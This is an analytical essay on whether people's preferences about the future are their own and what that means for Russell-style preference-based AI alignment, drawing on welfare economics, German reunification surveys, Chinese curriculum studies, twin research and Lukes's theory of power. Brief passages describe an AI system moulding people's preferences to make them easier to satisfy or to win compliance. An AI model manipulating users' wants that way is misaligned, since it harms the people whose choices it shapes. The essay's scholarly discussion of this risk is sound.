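# Whether human preferences about the future are people's own, and what follows for AI systems that act on them

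## What a preference about the future is, and why its origin matters

A preference about the future is a ranking of the ways a person's own life, or the society around her, could go. A man who would rather keep the family farm than move to the city has one, and so does a voter who wants her grandchildren to live under a parliament rather than a king. People pick up such preferences from parents, neighbours, schools, religions and governments, some of which benefit when people want one thing rather than another. Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether this makes a preference any less a person's own. The disagreement now bears on artificial intelligence (AI), because an influential proposal for keeping powerful AI systems safe is to have them find out what people prefer and bring it about. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) makes that proposal in *If We Succeed*,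 where he also admits that human preferences are plastic, meaning that experience seems to change them.

In a hypothetical case, a schoolgirl in a village where no woman holds office says she wants to marry early and not study further. Her school uses an AI system that advises pupils on what to do next. The system could act on her stated preference by helping her leave school and no longer mentioning scholarships, or it could keep telling her about other possible futures.

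### Preference and utility

A preference is a ranking of one outcome above another that helps explain what a person chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines it as a comparison between two things, so "she wants to marry early" is incomplete until we know what she wants it more than. The alternative could be six more years in the village school, or a scholarship in the capital that leads to a government post. She may never have ranked the government post, because she has never seen a woman in one.

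Economists attach numbers to preferences and call the numbers utility. The word used to mean pleasure, and on that older view a person preferred whatever gave her more of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and that social scientists should content themselves with the order in which people rank things. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern later brought the numbers back without the pleasure. Suppose a person's preferences among gambles meet certain conditions (one is transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). Then each outcome $x_i$ has a number $u(x_i)$ such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility,

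$$U = p_1 u(x_1) + p_2 u(x_2) + \dots + p_n u(x_n),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of $x_i$.

Suppose the schoolgirl has three possible futures. She values studying and getting a post at 1, marrying early at 0.3, and studying but ending up with neither post nor husband at 0. She would therefore choose study over early marriage if it gave her a better than 30 per cent chance of a post. She has never met a woman with a post, and she puts her own chance at 5 per cent. Further study is then worth only 0.05 to her, so she says she wants to marry. Her friend says exactly the same, but would marry early even if the post were certain.

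Paul Samuelson, another economist, proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices alone. By that definition, the two girls have the same preference if both choose marriage. Most economists have not gone that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One reason to reject his definition is that large choices, such as those about higher education (the entry's example), depend on what a person believes will result as well as on what she wants. But even with beliefs included, the formula doesn't show how the girl came to want the marriage as much as she does. The 0.3 represents only how much she wants it compared with the other two futures.

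### Patience, aspirations and wishes for society

Some preferences about the future concern only when things happen. Patience is the readiness to wait for a larger benefit, and economists measure it with a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a benefit loses value as it recedes. Russell has a calculation that shows how much hangs on it. He supposes that AI raises everybody on Earth to a living standard that is respectable in a rich country, which would lift world income from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. At 5 per cent he values the gain at $13.5 quadrillion, or $6.8 quadrillion if it arrives in stages over twenty years. At 2 per cent the immediate version would come to about $34 quadrillion, with no fact about the technology changed. (Discounting a preference is something else. It means giving the preference less weight than its strength would earn, or none.)

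Aspirations are preferences about one's own life. The philosopher Derek Parfit called a desire "global" when it concerns a whole life or part of a life considered as a whole. "I want to marry early and not study further" is clearly a global desire. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* gives the standard use for the idea. An addict wants the next dose but not an addicted life, and a theory that counts only global desires can explain why the addiction is bad for him.

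People also have wishes for society, about justice, tradition or who should govern, that need not involve any benefit to themselves. These wishes make it hard to use the same preferences both to explain a person's choices and to measure how well her own life goes. An explanation of her choices has to include her commitments to other people and to custom, but most of those commitments seem not to count towards her own well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that one set of preferences can be strongly linked to both choices and well-being.

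The schoolgirl may have said this because she finds six more years of school too long to wait, because she wants to be a wife and mother for its own sake, or because she thinks a village is better off when women don't hold public office. An adviser who tries to change her mind about that last point is arguing about politics rather than advising her on a career.

### Welfare and paternalism

Preference satisfaction is a standard of welfare under which a person's life goes better the more of what she prefers comes about, even if she feels nothing when it does. Economists and many liberals favor it because nobody else has to judge what is good for her. The main alternatives measure welfare by her material conditions or her state of mind. Critics of the state-of-mind view complain that it gives no grounds for objecting to oppression when the oppressed are happy. The same objection applies to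 preference satisfaction when oppressed people want what they have. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued on such grounds against taking some preferences at face value.

The strength of the complaint depends on a distinction in *Desire-fulfillment theory*, a chapter of *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Well-Being*. Earlier welfare economists treated people's desires as an indirect measure of their states of mind. Later ones came to think that well-being consists in getting what one prefers. If preferences are only a measure, a bad upbringing can make them inaccurate, so it makes sense to ask where they came from. If well-being consists in satisfying preferences, the schoolgirl's preference for marriage isn't a measure of anything else and so can't be inaccurate. A theorist who still wants to ask about its origin must first say which preferences count.

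The usual response is to count only informed preferences, those a person would have with full information and clear reasoning. This helps the girl who thinks her chance of a post is 5 per cent, if the true figure is 50, but it may do nothing for her friend, who has the facts right. It is also hard to work out what anyone's informed preferences would be, and when an outsider tries, the result tends towards paternalism.

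Paternalism means overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions: the act interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, that person has not consented to it, and whoever does it acts only because they believe it will improve the person's welfare or promote the person's interests or values. Secretly discarding the schoolgirl's leaving papers for her own good would meet these conditions, but telling her about a scholarship would not.

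Weak paternalists interfere only with means that would defeat a person's own ends, so they might step in for the girl who really wants the post and has misjudged her chances. Only a strong paternalist, who thinks people can be mistaken about ends, would override her friend. The origin of a preference matters directly to a separate distinction, between soft and hard paternalism. The glossary of *Paternalism* (Grill, 2012) defines hard paternalism as overriding a choice known to be "sufficiently voluntary to be genuinely hers". If the friend's wish to marry is not genuinely hers, overriding it is not hard paternalism, and many people who would otherwise object lose their main objection. A judgement about how somebody's mind was formed can therefore permit a great deal of interference.

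Both girls are also children. John Stuart Mill thought that anyone who interferes with an adult of sound mind for her own good bears the burden of proof, but that when she is a child, the burden falls on those who object. By his rule, the adviser needs less justification to interfere, and so do the girl's parents, who may be arranging the wedding.

### Russell's proposal and the plasticity of preferences

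AI researchers have generally given a machine a fixed objective and left it to find the means. Russell calls this the standard model and thinks it is a mistake, because people cannot write down what they want completely and correctly, and a capable machine will pursue what they wrote down anyway. In his alternative, the machine pursues people's own objectives while remaining uncertain what they are. He defines these objectives as "preferences among lotteries over complete futures". A lottery, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a complete future includes everything that follows from a choice. For the schoolgirl, that includes both the wedding and the forty or fifty years after it.

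The formal version is the assistance game, in which a human and a robot act in the same world and the robot's job is to maximise the human's reward. In the simplest version, the human knows this reward and the robot does not. The robot starts with a probability for each reward function she might have and revises these probabilities as she acts. Russell counts a very wide range of things as evidence, including choices, inaction, commands, requests, artefacts and social structures. Under suitable assumptions, a robot that is uncertain about her reward has no incentive to stop her from switching it off, because her reaching for the switch is information about what she wants. It also tends to leave alone the parts of the world whose value it does not know, and even when it knows nothing about her preferences, it will take actions that widen her options. In the village, that would presumably mean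 keeping her school place open.

Critics asked Russell whose values he meant to put into the machines. He replied that he would put in nobody's, in a passage from his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that Gardels reprints in *Human-Compatible AI*. Russell prefers the word "preferences" to "values" because he means something close to utility, which covers anything "from pizza to paradise". He wants machines to predict which life each person would prefer, and there could be billions of these predictive models, one for each person. This is a good answer to the worry that engineers will impose their own values, but it doesn't address the possibility that other people have already shaped the preferences being predicted.

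Russell lists the plasticity of human preferences among the open problems of his approach. He finds it hard to explain how anyone could rationally change her own preferences, because the change makes her future self less likely to do what she now wants. For example, a girl who wants to marry early has a reason to avoid any school that might change her mind. Yet babies lack the detailed, culturally informed preferences of adults, so preferences must change somehow. Russell conjectures that this process resembles inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring goals from behaviour. On this view, children watch the people around them, infer what those people want, and come to want it too.

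Russell offers this as a guess, with no study behind it, and he does not draw out an awkward consequence. Every woman the schoolgirl has watched married early and stayed out of office. She might infer that they made the best of their situation if she knew all the options that were closed to them. Without that knowledge, the simplest explanation of their behaviour is that women want to live this way. She would then come to prefer the life that her grandmother had been constrained to live.

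The same learning also produces things few people would give up. In the interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell says there is nothing natural about scientific curiosity, which emerged over thousands of years of culture, and asks what kind of culture produces adults who keep their curiosity and autonomy. So coming from other people cannot by itself count against a preference, because that would rule out every preference.

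Russell worries that a machine might gradually mold a person's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. He adds that the problem is familiar, since culture and propaganda already mold preferences "to facilitate their compliance with existing power structures". He gives the remark about culture and propaganda one sentence and no evidence, and he does not connect it with Sen, whose work he cites in that essay only for the problem of comparing one person's preferences with another's.

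### The problem

Put together, Russell's proposal and his remark yield a short argument.

1. AI systems should do what people want.
2. Other people partly made what people want.
3. So AI systems that do what people want may serve those other people.

The "may" is needed because people who shape a preference don't always benefit when someone acts on it. A father who brings up his daughter to love reading, for example, gets little out of it. The conclusion applies only when those who shaped the preference do benefit, and how often that happens is a question of fact.

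The first premise describes much current practice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) identifies defining human values in terms of preferences as a prominent approach in the field, and Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, reports that most widely used AI systems rest on the assumption that following people's preferences means following their values. *Positive Alignment* (2026) calls purely preference-based alignment "structurally inadequate", partly because social context keeps reshaping preferences and making them unstable. But instability doesn't determine whether a preference is a person's own, since she can change her mind every year and still think for herself, and a preference that somebody drilled into her at six may never change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises a more relevant problem. If satisfying expressed preferences is the whole standard, a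 system that wins people's compliance by shaping their wants can score as well as one that respects them. AI systems may themselves join the "other people" of the second premise. Russell told the World Economic Forum (2022) that somebody who gets hundreds of nudges a day can end up with preferences and beliefs far from those she started with.

Another response accepts that culture makes preferences and judges the culture by its effects. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that even if culture largely determines what people prefer, we can still analyse how different cultural patterns affect human welfare. But that requires a measure of welfare other than those preferences, and the measure is also a product of history. The paper notes that many past cultures would have rejected or failed to understand the modern Western idea that individual freedom is a central source of flourishing.

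Either mistake does the schoolgirl serious harm. If the system believes her when it should not, it drafts her withdrawal from school and she is married within the year, which is hard to undo. The men who hold the village's offices then have one fewer possible rival, although nobody told the system to help them. She is also counted in the data as another girl who wanted to marry, and younger girls in the village see her choice.

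Now suppose the system wrongly discounts her stated preference for marriage. She may be in love, she may have correctly judged what schooling did for her cousins, or she may just want children more than a desk job. A system that keeps steering her towards the capital replaces her idea of a good life with its designers' idea. She cannot easily argue back, because anything she says in favour of marriage will sound like more proof of how thoroughly the village has shaped her.

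Russell asks whether a machine should serve a person's 2022 self, their 2035 self or some average over time. Consulting the girl's older self would not help the adviser decide, because her answer would tend to confirm whatever the adviser had done. If she marries, she may be a contented wife thirteen years later. If the adviser persuades her to take the scholarship, she may be a district officer who is glad that nobody went along with what she wanted at school.

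## How upbringing and culture form preferences

People rarely decide what to want. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, compares acquiring a preference to acquiring an accent, which a child can do on purpose but usually doesn't. Economists call preferences "endogenous" when a society helps to produce them in its members.

### How people learn what to want

Parents pass on preferences by instruction and by example, and schools teach what their governments want taught. Friends matter especially in adolescence. According to psychological research surveyed in *Constructive Alignment*, young people at that age become more sensitive to rewards and to their peers, and they care more about social approval and novelty.

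Bowles adds the economy to this list. A job determines whom a person meets, what she does all day and what she is rewarded for, and he thinks that habits formed at work spread to the rest of life. He describes an experiment by Paul Breer and Edwin Locke in which people spent less than four hours on assigned tasks and left with different views on apparently unrelated matters, including abstract values about the individual and society. He also borrows an example from the psychologist Leon Festinger, in which a factory worker becomes a foreman and starts giving orders, which clashes with the opinions he held as a worker. Festinger expected him to resolve the clash by quickly adopting other foremen's opinions, without anyone having to persuade him. Bowles suspects that unplanned influences like these are at least as powerful as indoctrination and advertising, though he admits that little of the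 evidence would convince a confirmed sceptic.

A change in what people do isn't always a change in what they prefer. A trader who bargains hard at work and is generous at home has adapted to the market without becoming a harder person. Bowles therefore counts a preference as changed only if people carry it into situations with different incentives from the ones that produced it. Carpenter (2005), in *Endogenous Social Preferences*, found in an experiment that anonymity and market competition each made people less concerned for others. Competition did so both by encouraging opportunism and through the market institution itself. By Bowles's standard, this would be a change in preferences only if the participants remained less concerned for others when the incentives were different. *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences* assumes that markets do have a lasting effect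 on preferences. In its economic model, people's attitudes to risk form through their exposure to market risks, so markets help to form the preferences that then determine market outcomes.

Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, modelled the parents. Their parents care about their children but judge a child's future life by their own tastes, which Bisin and Verdier call imperfect empathy. A devout mother thinks that her son will be better off devout. Suppose a share $q$ of the population has her trait. With effort, she can pass it on directly with probability $d$. If she fails, the boy copies somebody at random from the population. The chance that he ends up like her is

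$$P = d + (1-d)\,q.$$

Say the effort costs her $d^2/2$, and a child like herself is worth $V$ more to her than a child unlike her. One more unit of $d$ raises $P$ by $1-q$, so she does best by choosing

$$d = (1-q)\,V.$$

If $V = 0.5$ for everybody and nine people in ten are devout, a devout mother chooses $d = 0.05$. Her son still turns out devout about 90 per cent of the time, because nearly everyone he might copy is devout. A secular mother chooses $d = 0.45$, nine times as much effort, and about half her children turn out secular. Even so, the secular share grows from 10 per cent to 13.6 per cent in one generation, and keeps growing until the two groups are equal. Bisin and Verdier can thus explain why minorities often survive pressure to assimilate.

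The formula also applies to the schoolgirl whose village has never had a woman in office. If every woman there has married early, $q$ is close to 1 and her parents have no reason to push her to do the same. She may say truthfully that nobody ever told her to marry. An adviser looking for parental pressure would therefore find the least of it in villages where girls had the least chance of wanting anything else. Having different women to copy might change what she wants more than a change in her parents would, and girls in Indian villages raised their aspirations after women became village leaders.

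### Stigler and Becker's objection

For a long time, economists did not study how preferences form. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, quote Milton Friedman's justification that psychologists explain where wants come from and economists trace what follows from them. Albert and Hahnel reply that nobody can properly compare two economic systems without asking what each leads people to want.

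George Stigler and Gary Becker went further than Friedman in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They argued that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and should explain differences in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes. They used "price" broadly, to include the time as well as the money a person spends to get a given amount of enjoyment. Someone who has listened to a lot of music gets more out of each further hour of it, so the price of musical enjoyment, in this sense, has fallen for her. She goes to more concerts than her neighbour because of that experience, and the two may always have had the same basic tastes.

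On this view, the schoolgirl has the same basic tastes as a girl in the capital. She has spent her childhood learning to run a household, so marriage would put her skills to good use, while six more years of study would deprive her family of labour they can't spare. If her family were paid and she spent a summer in a government office, she would choose differently without any change in her tastes.

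Stigler and Becker had a good reason for not explaining behaviour by changes in taste, since that explanation fits any change in behaviour and so rules nothing out. Their own method has a similar weakness, because an economist who can postulate unobserved stocks of experience can also explain almost anything. Some of the disagreement is about what the word "preference" means. If a preference is a ranking that helps explain what a person chooses, then a concert-goer who now ranks a quartet above a football match has acquired a preference, even if her underlying tastes are the same, as Stigler and Becker would say. The factual disagreement is about whether people still choose differently once they face the same prices and institutions.

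### East and West Germans after reunification

Germany's division and reunification come close to a test of whether the system people grow up under shapes their preferences. The Allies' bargaining and the positions of their armies fixed the border in 1945, regardless of what Germans on either side wanted. From October 1990 both halves had the same political and economic system. *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2006) uses a household panel that asked people in 1997 and 2002 who should be responsible for the financial security of the unemployed, the sick, the old, families, and people who need care. The study has about 11,400 answers from the western sample and 7,000 from the eastern one, and many people answered in both years. It counts people as pro-state if they said "only the state" or "mostly the state".

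After allowing for age, income, education, occupation and family, having lived in the East raised the chance of a pro-state answer in 1997 by between 14.5 and 17 percentage points, depending on the question. The gap was far larger among the old. Easterners born after 1975, who had spent only childhood and early adolescence under communism, were 3 to 11 points more pro-state than westerners of the same age. Among people born in 1930 or earlier, the gap was 21 to 49 points. In the West, older people tended to be less pro-state than the young.

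Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln checked several simpler explanations than a change in preferences. One is that the East was poorer after 1990, and people in poor regions gain from redistribution. When they controlled for the money that each German state received from the other states and the federal government, about a quarter of the gap disappeared. Another is that the two halves might already have differed before the war. But their incomes per head had been almost identical, and in the elections of 1898 the future West seems, if anything, to have leaned more towards state intervention.

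Migration from the East is harder to rule out as an explanation. Around three million people left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. If they were mostly people who disliked an intrusive state, those who stayed would be more pro-state on average even if communism had changed nobody's mind. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln argued that a gap caused by migration would have persisted after reunification, whereas East Germans' answers moved towards the western ones by 2.3 to 6.9 points between 1997 and 2002. About two thirds of this shift came from individuals changing their answers, and the rest from the old dying and the young growing up. At that pace, the gap would close some 20 to 40 years after reunification.

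Convergence has since slowed. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln (2023), in *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, added the panel's answers from 2017 and found that the gap remained on all five questions. East and West Germans were on course to agree about support for the unemployed by about 2025. At the new pace, agreement would take another 98 years on support for the sick and another 208 on support for people needing care. People who answered in all three years did not converge significantly after 2002. The later convergence came from new cohorts replacing old ones, much as the political scientist Ronald Inglehart would have predicted. *Constructive Alignment* cites his view that early conditions form people's core values, so a society's values change mainly as its membership changes.

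The slowdown also weakens the answer to the migration problem. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln summarise the criticism that East and West already differed before the division and that the people who left were not a random sample. They think this doesn't undermine their findings, because individuals did converge and because the gap grows with years spent under the regime. But selective migration would produce a gap that stays nearly constant within individuals, as this one has since 2002. Those who left before 1961 came from the older generations, so selective migration could also help explain why the gap is widest among the old. Communism probably did change what people wanted, since selective migration can't account for the movement before 2002, but how much of the 14.5 to 17 points it caused is less certain than the original paper suggests.

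Events after 1990 could also explain some of the difference between East and West Germans. Nobody asked these questions before 1997, and by then East Germans had been through rapid privatisation and a steep rise in unemployment. *How to explain the German East–West divide* (2026) notes that East Germans remain less satisfied with how democracy currently works, although they no longer differ from West Germans on its general legitimacy. It adds that scholars commonly attribute the dissatisfaction to a widespread feeling among East Germans that they have been disadvantaged relative to the West. People who feel they were harmed by the market economy may want more from the state, regardless of what they learned in school.

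A 2018 module of the panel asked easterners about their lives in East Germany, and Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln used the answers to separate members of the ruling party and people in sensitive public jobs from those who had joined the opposition or the demonstrations of 1989 and 1990. The regime's supporters tended to be the most pro-state in 1997, but its opponents were also more pro-state than West Germans on all five questions, significantly so on four. Indoctrination alone is a difficult way to explain why people who had opposed the government apparently agreed with it that the state should look after the unemployed. They may have got used to a state that did, which Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln thought partly explained easterners' views in general.

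The other part of their explanation was that East Germans were much more likely to say that social conditions determine what becomes of a person. Someone who believes this will want more public support for the poor than someone who doesn't, even if both rank outcomes the same way. The survey answers therefore reflect both what people want and what they think is true. In the same way, two girls can both say they want to marry when only one of them has misjudged her chances of a government post.

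Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln also looked at around 870 people born between 1990 and 1999, after the Wall fell. Those with at least one parent from the East were more pro-state on two of the five questions, families and old age, though the result for old age was only marginally significant. Being born on eastern territory made no detectable difference. Parents' pro-state answers predicted their children's on all five questions. Bisin and Verdier would expect this of parents who hold a minority view in reunified Germany, and it suggests that a regime can keep influencing preferences for some time after it has ended.

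Other evidence on convergence is mixed. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln cite an international survey in which eastern attitudes to the state converged quickly and young people showed no gap, and laboratory experiments with students in which attitudes to solidarity and fairness didn't converge. *How much does culture matter for preferences for redistribution?* (2025) compares East and West Germans with immigrants in the same household panel. In 1997, East Germans who had stayed in the East differed more from West Germans on all five questions than Turkish immigrants in the West did. The difference between the two groups of Germans apparently came from forty-five years of separate government.

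### What schools can change

The German comparison can't show which part of life under communism shaped people's preferences, because a regime changes many things at once. China's eighth curriculum reform changed only one, the high-school politics textbook. Almost every province introduced the rewritten book between 2004 and 2010, with the year varying by province, and the education ministry said openly that schooling should form "a correct worldview". Only new pupils got the new book, while those who had started a year earlier kept the old one for all three years.

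Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University who had started high school between 2006 and 2009. If a province switched in 2008, they could compare its 2008 entrants with its 2007 entrants, and subtract whatever difference appeared between the same two years in provinces that didn't switch. In general form, the answer $y$ of student $i$, from cohort $c$ and province $p$, is

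$$y_{icp} = \gamma_c + \delta_p + \beta\,\text{New}_{cp} + \varepsilon_{icp},$$

where $\gamma_c$ absorbs anything common to a cohort, $\delta_p$ absorbs anything common to a province, $\text{New}_{cp}$ is 1 for students who had the new book and 0 for the rest, and $\varepsilon_{icp}$ is everything else about the student. The effect of the book is $\beta$.

Students who had used the new book trusted officials more, thought bribery less common and less useful, saw China as more democratic, and were warier of unrestrained markets and unrestrained democracy. On these subjects the book moved attitudes by about 10 to 20 per cent of a standard deviation. A shift of that size would take a student from the middle of a group of 100 past four to eight of the others. Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates. A persuasion rate is the share of people who came to hold a view because of the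 book, out of all those who wouldn't otherwise have held it. If 50 students in 100 would have trusted the courts anyway and the book raises the number to 54, it has persuaded 4 of the other 50, or 8 per cent. The median rate across all the questions was also 8 per cent, and on more than a quarter of them the rate exceeded 20 per cent. Earlier research had put the rate for the American channel Fox News at roughly 3 to 8 per cent.

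The government didn't get everything it wanted. Students' sense of national identity barely changed, and their enthusiasm for protecting the environment fell slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. Their reported political activity didn't change significantly either, but they were less likely to have bought stocks or bonds. The difference in investing is useful evidence because students who merely remembered the approved answer would have no reason to avoid the stock market.

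Students in a survey like this might repeat answers they have memorised. Cantoni and colleagues avoided exam-style questions, and students gave the full range of replies. Many were unflattering, with 65 per cent of students rating their trust in local government at 3 or lower out of 5. Trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general didn't change, as it might have if the new book had just made students more agreeable. Only 18.6 per cent of those invited answered the online survey, but the response rate didn't differ significantly between the two curricula. When the team later surveyed students in their dormitories with paper questionnaires, 8 of 12 groups of attitudes moved in the same direction as in the online survey. The results on the wisdom of the masses and political behaviour were quite different, so they deserve less confidence than the ones on trust.

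As in Germany, many of these answers are beliefs rather than preferences. Whether bribes are necessary, for example, is a question of fact. The new textbook also contained more facts about elections, which it mentioned 120 times, compared with twice in the old one. A student who read in it that villages elect their heads learned something true, whatever the ministry's motives. Wariness of markets is closer to a preference about how society should work.

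A course in Turkish primary schools targeted preferences more directly. In *Fostering Patience in the Classroom*, Sule Alan and Seda Ertac (2018) randomly assigned schools to teach the course or carry on as usual. After training, the children's own teachers used stories and exercises to get them to picture their future selves and think about how a choice now would affect them later. The children then chose between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later, and received what they chose. Those who had taken the course chose more patiently, and the difference was still there almost three years later. Alan and Ertac also found the difference in a second sample. Treated children were less likely to get a low mark for behaviour, which suggests that they were also more patient outside the experiment, as Bowles's standard requires.

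The Turkish course was randomly assigned, which rules out most of the doubts that apply to the German and Chinese comparisons. This also makes it the clearest case here of adults deliberately changing what children want, and few people would object to it. The children presumably still liked sweets, but they had become better at giving weight to their future selves, and many would probably thank their teachers for it. Anyone who objects to the Chinese textbook but not to the Turkish course must therefore be objecting to something other than deliberate shaping.

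### Patience across countries

Armin Falk and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, measured patience in 76 countries by asking some 80,000 people to choose between hypothetical payments now and later, and to rate their own willingness to wait. Average patience differed a good deal from country to country, but more than 85 per cent of the variation between individuals was among people in the same country.

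Differences between countries account for less than 15 per cent of the variation in patience, but culture may account for more, since countries contain many cultures and families within one village differ. Survey error also makes the national share look smaller, because it counts as variation within countries. Still, nationality is a poor guide to how patient a person is. An AI system that assumed every Swede was as patient as a typical Swede would often be wrong.

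Oded Galor and Ömer Özak (2016), in *The Agricultural Origins of Time Preference*, traced some of the differences in patience between countries to farming before industrialisation. They argue that where planting and waiting brought high yields, patient families prospered, had more surviving children and passed their patience on. They used the yield that soil and climate made possible, because actual harvests might depend on how patient the farmers were. Populations from high-yield regions are more oriented towards the long term today. The arrival of new crops after 1500 helped them separate the effect of the harvests from the possibility that patient people had settled on good land, because earlier settlers couldn't have known which fields would suit maize or potatoes. The pattern also appears among children of immigrants, who grew up far from the land their ancestors farmed.

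An association over so many centuries could have other causes, and Galor and Özak can't observe patience being passed down. But if they are right, some people's patience fits a harvest cycle their families haven't depended on for generations. No teacher or ruler intended that, and nobody benefits from it now.

### What twins can and cannot show

Children who resemble their parents may have copied them or may have inherited something from them. Researchers try to separate the two by comparing identical twins, who share essentially all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds normally grow up in one home. Let $a$ be the share of the variation in some trait that goes with genetic differences, and $c$ the share that goes with the environment that twins have in common. Then the correlations between twins should be

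$$r_{\text{identical}} = a + c, \qquad r_{\text{fraternal}} = \tfrac{1}{2}a + c,$$

and subtracting one from the other gives $a = 2(r_{\text{identical}} - r_{\text{fraternal}})$. If identical twins' answers correlate at 0.6 and fraternal twins' at 0.4, the genetic share, or heritability, is 0.4, the shared environment accounts for 0.2, and the remaining 0.4 comes from everything that makes identical twins differ, including mistakes in the questionnaire.

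In *Genetic Variation in Preferences for Giving and Risk Taking* (2009), David Cesarini and colleagues used experiments with Swedish twins to estimate that genes account for about a fifth of the variation in these preferences. In *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?* (2005), John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing estimated that genes account for roughly two fifths of the variation in an index of conservatism among American twins. Both estimates depend on the assumption that parents, friends and teachers treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the preferences being studied. Critics doubt this, and if they are right, the estimates are too high.

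Even a perfectly accurate estimate of heritability wouldn't show that a preference is fixed, because heritability describes the differences among people in one population at one time. Suppose communism had made every East German more pro-state by exactly the same amount. Twins in the East would have resembled each other just as much as before, so a twin study there would have found the same heritability and missed the regime's entire effect. Heritability can also change with age. Peter Hatemi and colleagues (2009) found no genetic influence on the political attitudes of American adolescents, whose differences were mostly associated with the homes they grew up in. A sizeable genetic influence appeared only in their early twenties, among those who had left home.

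People choose neither their genes nor their parents, so that result doesn't show that they become themselves once they get away from their parents. A genetic influence may also work through other people, for instance if a combative child gets into more arguments and ends up with firmer opinions. The unexplained remainder includes the effects of a different teacher or a bad illness, and errors such as a box ticked by accident, so it isn't a measure of free choice either.

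### From averages to one person

East Germany's communist state ran the schools, the press and television for four decades. If its rule caused the entire East–West gap of 1997, it changed the answers of about one East German in six, on balance. The Chinese textbook typically persuaded about one in twelve of the students who would otherwise have disagreed with it. These effects are large for social science, but most people still gave the answer they would have given anyway.

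The preferences people would have had "anyway" are the ones they would have formed under a different upbringing. West Germans, the comparison group, also had parents, schools and a government. The Chinese students who missed the new textbook had studied the old one, which the same party had written. Every study of this kind compares the results of two ways of shaping people, so a small effect shows that the results were similar but not how much either way contributed. To measure the whole contribution of upbringing, researchers would need people who had none, like the men in the Thomas Hobbes passage that Bowles quotes at the start, who spring out of the earth fully grown, like mushrooms.

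The averages are also of limited use to someone advising one person. Suppose a careful study found that growing up in villages without women in office made girls 15 percentage points likelier to want an early marriage, and that 60 per cent of the girls in such villages now want one. At least a quarter of the girls who want an early marriage would then have wanted something else if they had grown up in villages with women in office, but an adviser couldn't tell from the study whether a particular girl was one of them.

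## How elites influence what people want

Many people who would accept the Turkish course in patience would object to the Chinese textbook, probably because the Chinese government stood to gain from what pupils learned. In *Power*, an essay first published in 1974, Steven Lukes writes that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way that goes against B's interests. By this definition, the Turkish teachers influenced their pupils without exercising power over them, assuming that patience is good for children. Whether the Chinese government exercised power over its pupils depends on whether the textbook went against their interests. Asking the pupils can't settle that if the textbook helped to shape their answers.

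### Three dimensions of power

Lukes joined a debate among American political scientists about how to find out who runs a city. Robert Dahl had studied New Haven by counting whose proposals succeeded in decisions on urban redevelopment, schools and nominations for office. Different people won on different issues, so Dahl concluded that no single elite was in charge.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that Dahl could count only the disputes that took place, and so would miss the power of people who keep issues off the agenda. Lukes's best example comes from Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of two neighbouring cities in Indiana, which had similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary did not pass one until 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies, while Gary depended on one, US Steel, which had built the city. According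 to Crenson, US Steel hardly took part in the argument. Its executives would agree with campaigners that the pollution was terrible and then do nothing, and for years the company's reputation alone discouraged anyone from raising the matter. Crenson also compared interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that air pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

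The people of Gary presumably wanted clean air all along, but Lukes argued that the powerful can also shape what people want, so that no dispute arises. He called this the third dimension of power, after winning disputes and controlling the agenda. He thought it was the most effective use of power and also a fairly ordinary one, since it happens through schooling, the mass media and control over information. People may accept their place because they can't imagine another, think it's natural or believe God ordained it. Those who can't imagine another have an adaptive preference, meaning one that formed because the alternatives were out of reach. But a woman who thinks God wants her at home may know about the alternatives and reject them, so her preference need not be adaptive.

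Lukes thinks people can exercise this kind of power without intending to, as long as they could have acted differently and could have found out what they were doing. He thinks cigarette companies did not exercise power over their customers' lives before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. By the same rule, the farmers whose harvests may have made their descendants patient did not exercise power over those descendants. The men who hold office in the schoolgirl's village might have exercised power over her, even if it never occurred to them that she could want their jobs.

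### What would people have wanted otherwise?

Antonio Gramsci, an Italian communist who wrote his main work in Mussolini's prisons, wanted to know why workers so rarely rebelled. He thought that a ruling class governs by consent as well as by force, because churches, schools and newspapers spread its outlook until everyone takes it for common sense. He called this hegemony. In a passage that Lukes quotes, Gramsci says that a subordinate group can hold two conceptions of the world, one that it has borrowed from another group and repeats in words, and one of its own that appears only occasionally, in what the group does.

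Lukes points out that researchers can use the suggestion without believing that a whole class has a conception of its own. It gives them something to look for, which they need because shaped wants are hard to detect. When A and B openly disagree and A wins, we know what B would have done otherwise. But when they agree, anyone who suspects that A shaped B's wants must show what B would have wanted without A, and how A kept B from wanting it. Crenson could do both, because it is safe to assume that people prefer not to breathe poison, and he could see what similar people did in East Chicago, where US Steel was not dominant.

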